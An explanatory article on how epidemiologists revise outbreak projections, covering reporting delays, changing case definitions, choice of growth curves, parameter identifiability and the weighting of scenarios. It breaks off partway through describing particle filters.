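# Revising outbreak forecasts during an epidemic

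## What an outbreak projection contains and how it can miss

An outbreak projection is an estimate of how many people will catch an infectious disease, or would catch it under stated conditions, over the coming weeks or months. Governments use projections to plan their response, and researchers use them to decide what to study next. Epidemiologists usually fit a model to the counts so far, choosing parameter values that reproduce them, and then run the model forward. In the first weeks those counts are few, late and incomplete, and later counts commonly fall outside every curve the forecasters published. The forecasters then have to revise the projection, and the right revision depends on why it missed.

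### Counts, growth and R

Incident counts are the new cases in a day or week. Cumulative counts are all the cases reported so far. If 50, 80 and 80 people fall ill in three successive weeks, the cumulative count runs 50, 130, 210, which makes it harder to see that weekly cases stopped rising in the third week. The cumulative series also carries every past error forward. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, generated 500 artificial outbreaks at each of three levels of reporting noise and fitted the same simple model to both kinds of count. With cumulative counts, the intervals that should have contained the disease's true transmissibility 99% of the time contained it about 25% of the time. The fitting method assumes that the observations have independent errors, which running totals do not have.

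The growth rate, r, is the proportional daily increase in cases. An r of 0.07 means roughly 7% more new cases each day. While r stays constant, the count after t days is the starting count times e^(rt), and the doubling time is 0.693/r days.

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom one case infects, and R0 is its value before immunity or control measures. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1, but R alone does not determine how fast. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, point out that an early estimate of R0 = 2.2 came from a doubling time of 7.4 days, and that the same 2.2 fits an epidemic doubling every 3.5 days if people pass the infection on sooner. They also found that a growth rate of 0.25 a day fitted R0 values from 2 to 5, depending mostly on how much transmission they assumed before symptoms.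 The growth rate, r, matters more than R for projecting the number of cases next month.

### Forecasts, scenarios and why they spread so widely

A forecast gives probabilities for what will happen, while a scenario projection describes what would happen if stated assumptions held. Both rest on assumptions, as Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*. The forecaster includes the uncertainty about those assumptions in a single set of probabilities. The scenario modeller deliberately varies a few of them and usually does not say how likely each scenario is.

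In one illustration, Runge and colleagues combine an R0 of 2.2 or 3.0 with a gap of 3 or 4.5 days between one person's illness and the next, which gives four scenarios. A set like this is called an ensemble, as is a collection of simulated trajectories or of different models. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began work in December 2020, had several teams project the same scenarios and then pooled their results. The truth may lie outside such a set. A set of scenarios is a forecast only if it spans the full uncertainty and each scenario has a probability, which forecasters can then update as counts arrive.

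Every projection has a forecast origin, the last date whose data it uses, and a horizon, which is how far past the origin it extends. *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections*, a 2026 analysis of an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, used an origin of 14 July 2026 and a horizon of six months. Its three scenarios started from the same reported counts and ended at about 2,435, 3,508 and 10,839 cumulative cases.

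Spreads of that size come from compounding. Over 90 days, cases multiply by 512 if they double every 10 days and by about 23 if they double every 20 days. Forecasters often cannot distinguish between these growth rates (0.069 and 0.035 a day) in early data. If 20 people fell ill last week, the faster epidemic should produce about 32 cases this week and the slower one about 25, but chance alone routinely moves a weekly count of that size by five or six. The uncertainty hardly matters two weeks out, when the projections differ by a factor of 1.6, but at 90 days they differ by a factor of more than 22.

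### What a reported count is

A case is reported only after infection, symptoms, a decision to seek care, a test, a result and an entry in a database. Each step takes time, and people drop out at every one. *Nowcast-It*, which describes software for adjusting counts for delay, gives reporting delays of several days for influenza and Ebola, months for tuberculosis and years for AIDS. Counts also dip on weekends because few offices report then.

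Reporting delays distort the most recent counts, which forecasters most want. Suppose 100 people fall ill every week, and half of them enter the records that same week and the rest a week later. At the end of the fourth week, the counts by date of illness are 100, 100, 100 and 50, so the epidemic appears to have halved although it is steady. Epidemiologists arrange these data in a "reporting triangle", with a row for each date of illness and a column for each length of delay. The latest rows are still missing their entries for longer delays. Nowcasting means estimating those entries from past delays. Without it, the recent counts are biased downward, as *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* explains.

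Missing cases distort a projection less if the share missed stays constant. If surveillance catches one case in five throughout, the reported curve is a fifth of the height of the true one but has the same growth rate. But if the share changes, the reported growth rate can mislead. *Doubling Time of the COVID-19 Epidemic by Province, China* notes that a lengthening doubling time means slower spread only if the reporting rate has not changed.

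China's first COVID-19 wave is the clearest measured example of how changing case definitions can distort a projection. The National Health Commission issued seven versions of its case definition between 15 January and 3 March 2020. The first required a link to Wuhan, several clinical signs and a full genome sequence of the virus. The fifth included patients in Hubei province who had signs of pneumonia on a scan, even without a laboratory test. In *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve*, Tsang, Wu and colleagues (2020) estimated that successive changes raised the share of infections counted as cases by factors of 7.1, 2.8 and 4.2. Before the lockdown of 23 January, the unadjusted growth rate was 0.15 to 0.19 a day, a doubling time of 3.6 to 4.5 days. Adjusting for the changes reduced it to 0.08 to 0.10, a doubling time of 7.0 to 8.7 days. For Wuhan, a 30-day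 projection would have multiplied cases by about 100 using the unadjusted rate and by about 11 using the adjusted one. The adjustment relies on a simple model of exponential growth followed by exponential decline, so the exact factors should be treated with some caution, but the gap between the two growth rates is too wide to ignore.

Changes in testing can also bias estimates of how fast a disease spreads, though not all do. In *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices on estimates of COVID-19*, Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues (2020) simulated an epidemic in a population of one million and varied the testing practices. When the share of true cases that got a test rose steadily, the estimate of R0 was too high. A sudden change in who qualified for a test temporarily threw off the running estimate of R by up to a factor of two. Extra tests that reached only people without the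 disease biased neither estimate. A change in the reporting delay was the hardest to notice, because it biased the estimates while the percentage of tests coming back positive stayed about the same.

Counts also change when officials reclassify people. During the 2026 Ebola outbreak, suspected cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo fell from 906 to 116 in four days because investigators found that hundreds of them had other diseases or just a fever, according to Reuters' *WHO says suspected Ebola cases drop to 116 after hundreds ruled out* (2026). Confirmed cases jumped over roughly the same period, partly because laboratories were working through a backlog of old samples. In *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026), WHO warned that newly reported cases were "not necessarily newly acquired infections". A forecaster that week would have seen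 a collapse or a surge depending on whether they fitted suspected or confirmed cases.

### Four ways to miss

A projection can miss because a parameter such as the growth rate is wrong, even if the model has the right form. Most early publications on COVID-19 put the doubling time at 5 to 7 days, but Pellis and colleagues found that confirmed cases in Europe doubled about every 3 days before strong control measures. A forecaster who assumed a six-day doubling time would have expected cases to multiply 32-fold in a month, while a three-day doubling time gives roughly a 1,000-fold increase. Forecasters can correct this error by re-fitting the growth rate to newer counts.

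A projection can miss because a scenario assumption did not come true, even if the calculation was sound. People's own actions cause much of this. In early 2020, researchers at Imperial College London projected that millions would die without social distancing. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* recounts that major national action in the United States and Britain came only after that projection, and after signs of the epidemic were widespread, and that the epidemic then diverged from the worst-case scenarios. Fear can also change behaviour without a government order, and during COVID-19 people often acted before the rules changed. In Liberia in 2014, Ebola slowed before the enlarged international response arrived, probably because people kept their distance, isolated patients and changed how they buried the dead.

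Case counts are slow to reflect a change in control measures. Britain asked people with symptoms to isolate from 13 March 2020, but confirmed cases kept growing at the old pace for about nine days, rising roughly eightfold. During that time, a projection that assumed no control measures would still have looked right. The remedy is to drop scenarios whose conditions no longer hold, add new ones, or shift weight between scenarios.

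A projection can miss because its curve has the wrong shape. Some curves keep rising until the population runs out of people to infect, while others bend early. For Liberia in 2014, one research group fitted a transmission model with six estimated parameters to data from the Monrovia area and projected that, without further measures, about 27% of the population there would catch Ebola. Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues (2014), in *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase*, fitted a logistic curve, which always levels off, to the national counts and projected a final total of around 5,000 reported cases, about 0.1% of the country's population. Their curve did better on the reports available that October, but a logistic curve could not follow Guinea's two-phase epidemic. If a curve bends in the wrong place or fails to bend, forecasters have to change the curve itself, because a new growth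 rate will not correct it.

A projection can appear to miss when the epidemic is following the projected course but the way cases are counted has changed, as with the Chinese case definitions. The remedy is to correct the counts and leave the projection alone, because re-fitting to counts inflated by a reporting backlog would add an error to a correct projection.

A single count often fits all four explanations. Suppose health workers record 100 new cases a week at the forecast origin, and a forecaster expects the weekly number to double every 10 days. The forecaster therefore projects 400 cases a week on day 20 and 1,600 on day 40. On day 20, health workers record 200 a week. Each row below produces that count.

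| Cause | What happened | Weekly count on day 40 | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter | Cases were doubling every 20 days all along | 400 | Re-fit the growth rate |
| Failed assumption | A control measure stopped growth on day 10 and cases stayed level | 200 | Change the scenarios |
| Wrong shape | Growth slowed steadily from the start, reached zero on day 20 and kept falling | 100 | Change the curve |
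| Changed data | Cases kept doubling every 10 days, but from day 15 laboratories confirmed only half the share they had before | 800 (1,600 on the old basis) | Correct the counts |

The earlier counts help a little. On day 10 the four scenarios give about 141, 200, 168 and 200 a week, but two of these are still identical, and in practice chance and reporting delay would obscure the other differences. Most of the help has to come from data other than case counts. Pitzer and colleagues recommend tracking the number of tests and the share that are positive. Pellis and colleagues compared confirmed cases in Italy with hospital and intensive-care occupancy, which depends less on testing policy, and found similar growth. To check for a wrong shape, King and colleagues ran 500 simulations from each fitted Ebola model and compared them with the real series. In Guinea and Liberia the real counts were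 smoother from week to week than almost all the simulated ones, which suggests that the model was wrong in some respect even though its overall trend looked fine.

A second data series can also mislead if it responds slowly. Childs, Kain and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of long-term non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19*, re-examined a model they had built in March 2020 for Santa Clara County, California. They had fitted it to deaths because limited testing made case counts unreliable. The model held the effect of the county's stay-at-home order constant. They refitted it for every week from 1 April to 24 June, and by late May it gave a stable R of about 0.64, which implied a fading epidemic. The county was already relaxing its restrictions and reported cases had begun to climb, but deaths were still low, so R barely changed with each new fit in June.

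## Re-fitting growth parameters to new counts

Re-fitting the Santa Clara County model every week did not change the decisions to fit it to deaths and to hold the effect of the stay-at-home order constant. Every re-fit involves decisions like these. The forecaster first chooses a series of counts, a window of dates, a curve and a model of the errors, then estimates the parameters, checks how well the curve fits and runs it forward from the new forecast origin.

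### The counts and the window

The series should contain one kind of count, such as confirmed cases by date of illness, recorded the same way throughout. If officials changed the case definition, the forecaster has to adjust the older counts or start the fitting window after the change.

Counts from the first weeks of an outbreak often reflect chance and a surveillance system that is still being set up. *Forecasting and Uncertainty in Modeling the 2014-2015 Ebola Epidemic in West Africa* (Eisenberg, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2015) therefore starts each country's series roughly where consistent exponential growth began. It ends each series on 1 October 2014, because the international response escalated after that date and reporting became erratic.

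Reporting delays also leave the counts at the end of the window incomplete. In Yemen's 2017 cholera epidemic, the newest week always looked too low at first, according to *Transmission dynamics of cholera in Yemen, 2017*. Even a few incomplete days can greatly lower the fitted growth rate. Suppose cases are growing 5% a day, and a forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithms of the last 14 daily counts. If the last three days are missing 20%, 40% and 60% of their cases, the fitted growth rate is 0.7% a day, and the estimated doubling time rises from 14 days to about 100. Forecasters avoid this by nowcasting those days or leaving them out.

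### The curves

Forecasters usually write growth curves in terms of C, the cumulative count, but fit the daily or weekly increase in C to the incident counts.

| Curve | Equation | What the parameters mean |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dC/dt = rC | r is the growth rate, which stays constant |
| Generalised growth | dC/dt = rC^p | p, from 0 to 1, sets how much growth slows as cases accumulate. At 1 growth is exponential, at 0.5 daily cases rise in a straight line, and at 0 they stay level |
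| Logistic | dC/dt = rC(1 − C/K) | K is the ceiling, the final number of cases |
| Generalised logistic | dC/dt = rC^p(1 − C/K) | p and K as above |
| Richards | dC/dt = rC[1 − (C/K)^a] | a sets how late and how sharply the curve bends. At 1 it is the logistic |
| Gompertz | dC/dt = rCe^(−bt) | b is the rate at which growth fades with time, however many people have fallen ill |

In only some of these models is r the growth rate. In the generalised growth model, the cumulative count C grows at a relative rate of r·C^(p−1) per day, which falls as C rises when p is below 1. In *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting*, Liyanage, Chowell and colleagues (2025) fitted several curves to the same weekly US mpox counts and got an r of 1.9 from the generalised logistic and 0.92 from the Richards curve. Comparing those two values makes no sense,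 and neither does carrying r over from one curve to another.

The curves also differ in when new cases peak. In a logistic curve, they peak when C reaches half of K. In a Richards curve, they peak when C reaches K(1 + a)^(−1/a), which is 43% of K with the a of 0.36 that Liyanage and colleagues estimated for mpox. A Gompertz curve levels off at C(0)·e^(r/b), where C(0) is the starting count, and new cases peak at 37% of that ceiling if r is greater than b.

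Real outbreaks often grow more slowly than exponentially. Chowell and Viboud (2016), in *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, report an average p of about 0.6 for district-level Ebola outbreaks in West Africa. The estimate was close to 1 in Margibi, Liberia, and near 0.1 in Kenema, Sierra Leone. Estimates for the 1918 influenza pandemic in San Francisco and a 1905 plague epidemic in Bombay were above 0.85. Possible reasons for low values include behaviour change and infections staying within clusters of close contacts.

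### Errors, estimates and checks

Least squares picks the parameter values that minimise the sum of squared gaps between the curve and the counts. It weights every squared gap equally, so a 10% miss on a count of 1,200 adds nine times as much to the sum as a 10% miss on a count of 400. The alternative is to assume a probability distribution for the counts and pick the parameter values that make the observed counts most likely. A Poisson distribution sets the variance equal to the expected count. Outbreak counts usually vary more than that because cases occur in clusters and offices report in batches. A negative binomial distribution allows for this extra variance.

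The choice of error distribution can affect the interval more than the estimate. Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, fitted a generalised logistic curve to 63 days of influenza cases from San Francisco in 1918. The upper end of the 95% interval for r was 3% above the lower end with Poisson errors and 14% above it with negative binomial errors. Both intervals are probably too narrow for real-time use, since the researchers restricted K to a range based on the epidemic's known final size.

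Forecasters often use a parametric bootstrap to get intervals for the parameters and the forecast, a method that Chowell, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2024) describe in *GrowthPredict*, a software tutorial. Forecasters add random noise of the assumed kind to the fitted curve to make, say, 300 artificial series, then re-fit the curve to each one. The middle 95% of the 300 estimates of a parameter is its interval. Running all 300 curves forward with noise added gives the interval for the forecast. The forecast interval assumes that the curve has the right shape and that its parameters will not change.

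Forecasters can check the fit by looking at the residuals, which are the gaps between the counts and the curve. A run of residuals with the same sign means that the curve bends in the wrong place. Forecasters can also compare the real series with simulations from the fitted model, as King and colleagues did for Ebola. To compare curves with different numbers of parameters, they often use the corrected Akaike information criterion, which penalizes each extra parameter, more heavily when there are few counts.

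### Three curves from the same start

Suppose an outbreak has 1,000 cumulative cases and the total is growing 5% a day. If growth is exponential, the total after 90 days is 1,000 × e^(0.05 × 90), or about 90,000.

For generalised growth with p = 0.8, a total of 1,000 initially grows at 5% a day if r = 0.199. The solution, C(t) = [r(1 − p)t + C(0)^(1−p)]^(1/(1−p)), then simplifies to 1,000 × (1 + 0.01t)^5, which gives about 24,800 on day 90. The first doubling takes 15 days and the fourth takes 23.

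A logistic curve with a ceiling of 20,000 needs an r of 0.0526, because the factor (1 − C/K) already takes 5% off the growth rate at 1,000 cases. The solution is C(t) = K/(1 + 19e^(−rt)), and the total on day 90 is about 17,100. (A Gompertz curve with the same start and the same ceiling gives only about 10,300. Forecasters used curves of both kinds for the 2026 Ebola outbreak in Congo.)

These curves give different weekly counts by the fourth week, but a forecaster does not know in advance that growth began at 5% and has to estimate r from the same counts. A fairer test is whether an exponential curve with a re-fitted r can closely match the other two. The table shows new cases in each of the first four weeks.

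| Curve | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Total on day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 5% a day | 419 | 595 | 844 | 1,198 | 90,000 |
| Generalised growth, p = 0.8 | 403 | 523 | 668 | 842 | 24,800 |
| Exponential re-fitted to the generalised growth counts | 406 | 519 | 663 | 849 | 34,000 |
| Logistic, ceiling 20,000 | 414 | 567 | 762 | 994 | 17,100 |
| Exponential re-fitted to the logistic counts | 419 | 561 | 751 | 1,006 | 53,000 |

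The re-fitted exponentials grow by 3.5% and 4.2% a day. They differ from the weekly counts by at most 13 cases, which is less than the typical chance variation even with Poisson errors (20 for a count of 400 and 32 for a count of 1,000). No statistical test on four weeks of data would reliably reject them. Yet on day 90 one is 37% too high and the other is three times too high.

The curves differ in how much they bend, and over a few weeks a gentle bend looks much like a slightly slower exponential. Eisenberg and colleagues made the same point about Ebola. The West African data were still in the exponential phase up to 1 October 2014, and exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so two parameters are enough to fit it. Any model with more parameters could fit the data in many ways. Their good fits for Liberia had R0 values from 1.34 to 2.75.

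The ceiling, K, is hardest to estimate because it enters the logistic equation only through the factor (1 − C/K). With 1,000 cases so far, a ceiling of 200,000 reduces growth by 0.5%, and a ceiling of one million reduces it by 0.1%. A growth rate of 5% a day would become 4.975% or 4.995%, a difference too small to measure in an epidemic. K noticeably affects growth only when C is a sizeable fraction of it. In the example above, daily cases peak around day 56, when the total reaches 10,000.

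*Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* reports that the projected final size of Brazil's Zika epidemic stabilized only once the data ran slightly past the turning point. Supplying a turning point estimated from information other than case counts could improve earlier forecasts. Mosquito numbers in Brazil drop sharply from May each year, so the turning point probably had to come before then.

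### How much data each parameter needs

A parameter is structurally identifiable if unlimited, error-free observations would determine it. Liyanage and colleagues showed that the parameters of the growth curves above are structurally identifiable. The difficulty in estimating them therefore comes from short, noisy data, not from the equations. A parameter that such data can determine is called practically identifiable.

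Karami and colleagues measured this with an index, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the upper and lower ends of a parameter's 95% interval. An index of 1 means the upper end is ten times the lower end, and 0.1 means it is about 26% higher. They simulated epidemics from models with known parameters, fitted the same models to the first 10 to 100 time units of data, and repeated this 500 times for each setting, with 300 bootstrap re-fits each time. The variance of the counts was one (Poisson), six or eleven times the mean.

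The models were the exponential, generalised growth and generalised logistic curves, and several compartmental models. A compartmental model divides the population into groups, such as susceptible, infectious and recovered (SIR), and tracks how people move between them. An SEIR model adds a group of exposed people, who have caught the disease but cannot yet pass it on. The table shows the shortest window that brought the typical index below 1.

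| Parameter | Poisson counts | Noisier counts |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential: r | 20 | 20 |
| Generalised growth: r | 20 | 30 |
| Generalised logistic: r | 20 | 20–30 |
| Generalised logistic: K | 50 | 60 |
| SIR: transmission and recovery rates together | 10 | 10–20 |
| SEIR: transmission, incubation and recovery rates together | 70 | 30–50 |
| SEIR with symptomless cases: their transmission rate, one of four fitted parameters | more than 100 | 60–70 |

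The shortest window tested was 10 for SIR and 20 for the rest, so the smallest entries may overstate what is needed. In the last two rows, the cleanest counts unexpectedly need the longest window, so the thresholds are best read as approximate. It is clearer that early counts contain information about early growth and that the ceiling can't be estimated until about the peak.

A tenfold range is also a very lenient standard for a forecaster. With 20 time units of the noisiest counts, the interval for an exponential growth rate r of 0.14 ran from 0.091 to 0.161. If the units are days, those rates give doubling times of 7.6 and 4.3 days, and case numbers that differ eightfold after a month. With 50 units, the interval narrowed to 0.138 to 0.142. The generalised growth curve did much worse with 20 units of the noisiest counts. Its interval for p ran from 0 to 1, so the counts were compatible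 with both level daily cases and exponential growth.

With Poisson counts, the estimate of K at 20 time units was about 967,000, while the true value was 20,000. The simulated epidemic had reached only about 120 cases by then, 0.6% of its ceiling. Karami and colleagues had capped K at one million in the search, so the estimate mostly reflected that cap. With noisier counts, the interval for K started at about 73,000 and so excluded the true value.

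Longer windows did not always make the intervals reliable. At the longest window, 104 of the 135 combinations of model, parameter and noise had an index below 0.1. In 27 of those 104, the 95% interval contained the true value less than 90% of the time. For K with the noisiest counts, it contained the true value 42% of the time. These conditions were favourable, because each model was fitted only to data it had generated.

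Adding a second kind of data can help more than using a longer window. When Karami and colleagues tested the three-parameter SEIR fit at finer intervals, it needed 65 time units to get below an index of 1 with Poisson counts of new cases alone. With the number of people currently infectious added, it needed only 30, the shortest window they tried.

### Why cumulative counts give false precision

King and colleagues got intervals that were far too narrow from cumulative counts, because an error in one day's count carries into every later total. If a laboratory reports 50 cases too many on day 10, the incident series is 50 too high on that day only, while the cumulative series is 50 too high on that day and every day after. A method that assumes independent errors treats each of those days as independent evidence. If the daily errors are independent and have equal variance, the errors in the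 running totals on day s and a later day t have a correlation of √(s/t), which is 0.98 for days 20 and 21.

In 39-week simulations, King and colleagues got R0 about right on average with either cumulative or incident counts. But the fit to cumulative counts looked better than it should have. Running totals are smooth, and the method treated this smoothness as a sign of accurate measurement, so it estimated far less noise than there was. With either kind of count, the researchers add, forecast uncertainty also grew too slowly as the horizon lengthened, because their simple model was deterministic, meaning that it left out chance in who infects whom. They recommend fitting stochastic models, which include that chance, to incident counts.

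Published Ebola estimates are consistent with this. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, a review, compared 16 country-level estimates of R0 from the 2014 epidemic. The median interval was about 85% narrower in the 11 models fitted to cumulative counts than in the five fitted to weekly or similar counts. The models also differed in other ways, which may explain part of the gap.

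Researchers used cumulative counts in 2014 because WHO was publishing running totals. Eisenberg and colleagues point out that these totals sometimes fell when officials reclassified cases, so subtracting each total from the next would sometimes have given a negative number of new cases. They kept the cumulative counts but avoided the usual uncertainty intervals. Instead, they drew 1,000 sets of values for most of the parameters from realistic ranges, fitted the remaining two parameters for each set, and reported the whole spread of results. That spread depends on the ranges they thought realistic, but it is not an artefact of correlated errors. *Temporal Variations in the Effective Reproduction Number* instead used the new cases between consecutive WHO updates, which came two to nine days apart, divided by the number of days between them.

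### Letting the growth rate change

All the fits so far assume that the parameters are constant within the window. Forecasters can relax this assumption in several ways, but each makes the estimate noisier.

The simplest way to make the estimated daily growth rate, r, respond faster to change is to fit it to a shorter window of counts. If a forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithms of n daily counts, the standard error of r is σ√(12/(n³ − n)), where σ is the typical scatter of a logged count around the line. If σ is 0.2, so that daily counts are typically about 20% off, and the true r is 0.05, the 95% interval is about ±0.009 with a 28-day window, ±0.026 with 14 days and ±0.074 with seven. Halving the window makes the error nearly three times as large. With seven days, the interval includes both a shrinking epidemic and one that doubles every six days. Longer windows give steadier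 estimates but mix old growth with new, which delays the forecast's response to a change.

Down-weighting keeps all the data but gives older days less weight. If the weight halves every seven days, a count from four weeks ago has a sixteenth of the weight of today's. With a long series, the estimate of r is then about as noisy as with a plain 37-day window. Halving the weight every 2.7 days is about as noisy as a 14-day window. The main practical gain is that the effect of one odd day fades gradually, while with a plain window the estimate can jump when that day drops out.

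With a break date, the forecaster fits one growth rate before a known event and another after it. If growth changed ten days before the forecast origin and the forecaster fits the last ten days alone, the interval for the new rate is about ±0.043 under the same assumptions. If the two fitted lines have to meet at the break, the interval can shrink to about ±0.020, because the earlier counts fix where the new line starts. That is narrow for such a recent change, but it depends on knowing when growth changed in the reported cases, which is later than the date of the policy. If the forecaster searches the counts for a date instead, they can easily mistake a reporting backlog for a break.

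Cotta, Naveira-Cotta and Magal (2020), in *Mathematical Parameters of the COVID-19 Epidemic in Brazil*, used a transmission rate that was constant up to a set date and then declined exponentially. They fitted the model to data up to 29 March 2020, and its projection stayed within 5% of the reported cumulative total until day 65 of the epidemic. The counts then diverged from the projection, and the researchers redefined the model with new functions for the later phase. The 5% margin is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a cumulative total can stay within it while daily counts are much further off.

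The last option is to let the growth rate r drift, with each day's r equal to the previous day's plus a small random step. The forecaster chooses the typical size of the step. Large steps make the fit behave like one over a short window, and small steps make it behave like one over a long window. The drift also continues into the forecast. With a typical step of 0.005 a day, it alone makes the number of new cases four weeks ahead uncertain by a factor of about 2.4 in either direction. A forecast that assumes a constant r leaves out this real uncertainty.

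*Data-driven estimation of the instantaneous reproduction number and growth rates* re-estimated both r and p sequentially for the 2022 mpox outbreaks in seven European countries. Most estimates of p were below 0.5. The study first smoothed the counts, which spreads each day's error over neighbouring days and reintroduces some of the problems of cumulative counts. Filters extend sequential re-estimation by updating many simulated trajectories at once as counts arrive.

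### When to change the curve

Sometimes the estimated parameter keeps changing because the forecaster is fitting the wrong type of curve. In the generalised growth example, an exponential fitted to each successive four weeks gives a growth rate of 3.5% a day for weeks 1 to 4, 2.8% for weeks 5 to 8 and 2.4% for weeks 9 to 12. Each exponential appears to fit its own four weeks well, but its projection is too high. Generalised growth with p = 0.8 and a single r describes all twelve weeks.

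Plotting the estimates from successive windows, as the software in Chowell and colleagues' tutorial does, can help explain why they change. Scatter around a constant level suggests noise, and a single jump suggests a change in transmission or reporting. A steady movement in one direction suggests that the fitted curve is the wrong one, although the counts would look the same if people were gradually becoming more careful.

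Fitting the wrong curve to more data can increase the error. Chowell and Viboud simulated 500 outbreaks that grew only slightly slower than exponentially, with p = 0.96, r = 0.4 and five days between generations of cases. When they fitted an exponential to three, four and five generations, the bias in r grew each time, and forecasts for the next three generations quickly diverged from the truth. Without chance variation, their simulated curve goes from one case on day 0 to about 217 on day 15 and 18,000 on day 30. An exponential through the first two of those points reaches about 47,000 on day 30.

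The argument against switching to flexible curves is that they need more data. Early on, a forecaster who adds p or K to the model mostly gets a wider interval, and has little basis for choosing among curves that bend. Liyanage and colleagues found that the Richards curve fitted the mpox counts best and the generalised logistic fitted Ebola best, but they judged this on series that ran past the peak. Even then, the parameters can take time to settle. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* reports that, in the second phase of Toronto's 2003 SARS outbreak, the estimated r of a Richards curve fell from 0.557 with data to 25 May to 0.236 with data to 29 May, then rose to 0.367 by 6 June. The estimated ceiling went from 223 to 271 to 249. A single Richards curve also levels off only once, so the researchers needed a multistage version to cover both phases.

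I think the wider interval is usually the better error to make.

 A narrow interval around the wrong curve gives no warning, whereas a wide one at least tells decision-makers how little the counts have settled.

A forecaster who fits a slowing curve before the counts slow is also making an assumption about the future, and the projection can depend heavily on it. *Early Epidemic Dynamics of the West African 2014 Ebola Outbreak* fitted a model with two parameters, R0 and a damping term that slows transmission as the outbreak goes on. The best fit had a damping term of 0.009 and projected a final size of more than 140,000 cases. Raising the term to 0.014 from September 2014 onward cut the projection to fewer than 10,000. When a projection is this sensitive to a small change, publishing the alternatives as separate scenarios is safer than relying on the best fit.

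## Choosing which scenarios to keep, drop or add

Once a forecaster has published several scenarios, new counts will match some of them better than others. The forecaster can discard those that fit poorly, weight each one by how well it fits, or keep adjusting all of them as counts arrive. The same methods work for three scenarios or thousands of simulated epidemics, each of which is a member of the ensemble.

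### Discarding simulations that miss

The simplest method is rejection, which statisticians call approximate Bayesian computation. The forecaster starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which parameter values seemed plausible before the new counts. They draw values from the prior, use them to simulate an epidemic, and keep the run only if it comes close enough to the reported counts. They repeat this until they have kept enough runs. The method suits detailed simulations of individual people, because forecasters can run such a model even if they can't write a formula for the probability of a given set of counts.

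Almost no simulation run matches the observed counts exactly, as *Approximate Bayesian Computation* explains, so the forecaster has to choose a tolerance, the largest mismatch at which a run is still kept. They also choose what to compare, and *Epydemix*, a Python package for epidemic modelling, lets them use either the whole series of counts or only summaries such as the height of the peak.

The tolerance can make the result look more certain than it is. Suppose weekly cases rise from 100 to 200 in 21 days, and a forecaster tries smooth curves with growth rates spread evenly from −0.05 to 0.10 a day. A tolerance of 10% keeps about 6% of the curves, with doubling times of 18 to 25 days. But if weekly counts are typically off by 30%, the data are compatible with doubling times from 11 to 139 days. The range is narrow because the tolerance in effect treats the count as accurate to within 10%.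 Simulations that include chance and reporting error avoid this problem, but with them, a wide tolerance makes the range too wide.

A COVID-19 modelling team in Victoria, Australia, used rejection for outbreaks that were too small for curve fitting. *COVID-19 epidemic modelling for policy decision support in Victoria, Australia 2020–2021* (Scott, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2023) describes a Kappa variant outbreak that grew from one diagnosis on 24 May 2021 to 45 within seven days and 58 within ten. The team started each simulation with one infected person. They kept a run if the virus spread, the first person went undiagnosed, and the model produced 43 to 65 diagnoses after seven days and 53 to 80 after twelve. They collected 1,000 such runs.

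An outbreak can start fast because the virus spreads easily or because a few early patients happened to infect many people. The retained runs include both cases. A forecaster who fitted a growth rate to the first ten days would attribute all of the speed to how easily the virus spreads.

Rejection uses a strict cutoff, so a run with 65 diagnoses counts fully while one with 66 is discarded. It also needs more computation as counts accumulate, because fewer runs match all of them. Forecasters can repeat the procedure as data arrive. *Dynamic calibration with approximate Bayesian computation for a microsimulation of disease spread* notes that if the range of accepted parameter values keeps moving, the disease or people's response to it may be changing.

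### Weighting members by likelihood

Weighting adjusts each member's probability instead of using a cutoff to keep or drop it. The forecaster multiplies each member's prior probability by its likelihood, which is the probability of the observed count if that member were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose three scenarios start at 100 cases a week, with doubling times of 7, 10 and 14 days. The forecaster considers them equally likely and assumes a typical error of 0.3 on the logarithmic scale, or about 30%. On day 21 the weekly count is 200.

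| Doubling time | Prediction for day 21 | Distance from 200, in multiples of the typical error | Relative likelihood | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 800 | 4.6 | 0.00002 | 0.00004 |
| 10 days | 429 | 2.5 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 14 days | 283 | 1.2 | 0.51 | 0.93 |

The effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, indicates roughly how many scenarios still carry substantial weight. Here it is about 1.15 out of 3, so one scenario has nearly all the weight.

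Cases doubled in 21 days, which is slower than in any of the three scenarios. Weighting the scenarios cannot correct for this because it only redistributes probability among them. The weighted average prediction for day 42 is about 875 cases a week, while a 21-day doubling time gives 400.

The weights don't show whether any scenario fits well, because they add up to 1 however badly the scenarios fit. A single count of 200 isn't strong evidence against the 14-day scenario, which is only 1.2 typical errors away. But if the count on day 42 is 400, that scenario's weight will be above 99.999% even though its forecast was 800. Forecasters therefore have to compare the best scenario with the counts as well as with the other scenarios. If its forecasts repeatedly miss in the same direction, the set of scenarios is probably too narrow.

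### Updating members continuously

A filter repeats the weighting every time a count arrives and carries the result forward. In a particle filter, each member (or particle) is a complete possible state of the epidemic, such as the current number of infectious people and the current R. Steyn, Parag and colleagues (2025), in *A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models*, set out the cycle:

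1. Run every member forward to the date of the next count, with random variation.
2. Weight each member by the likelihood of that count.
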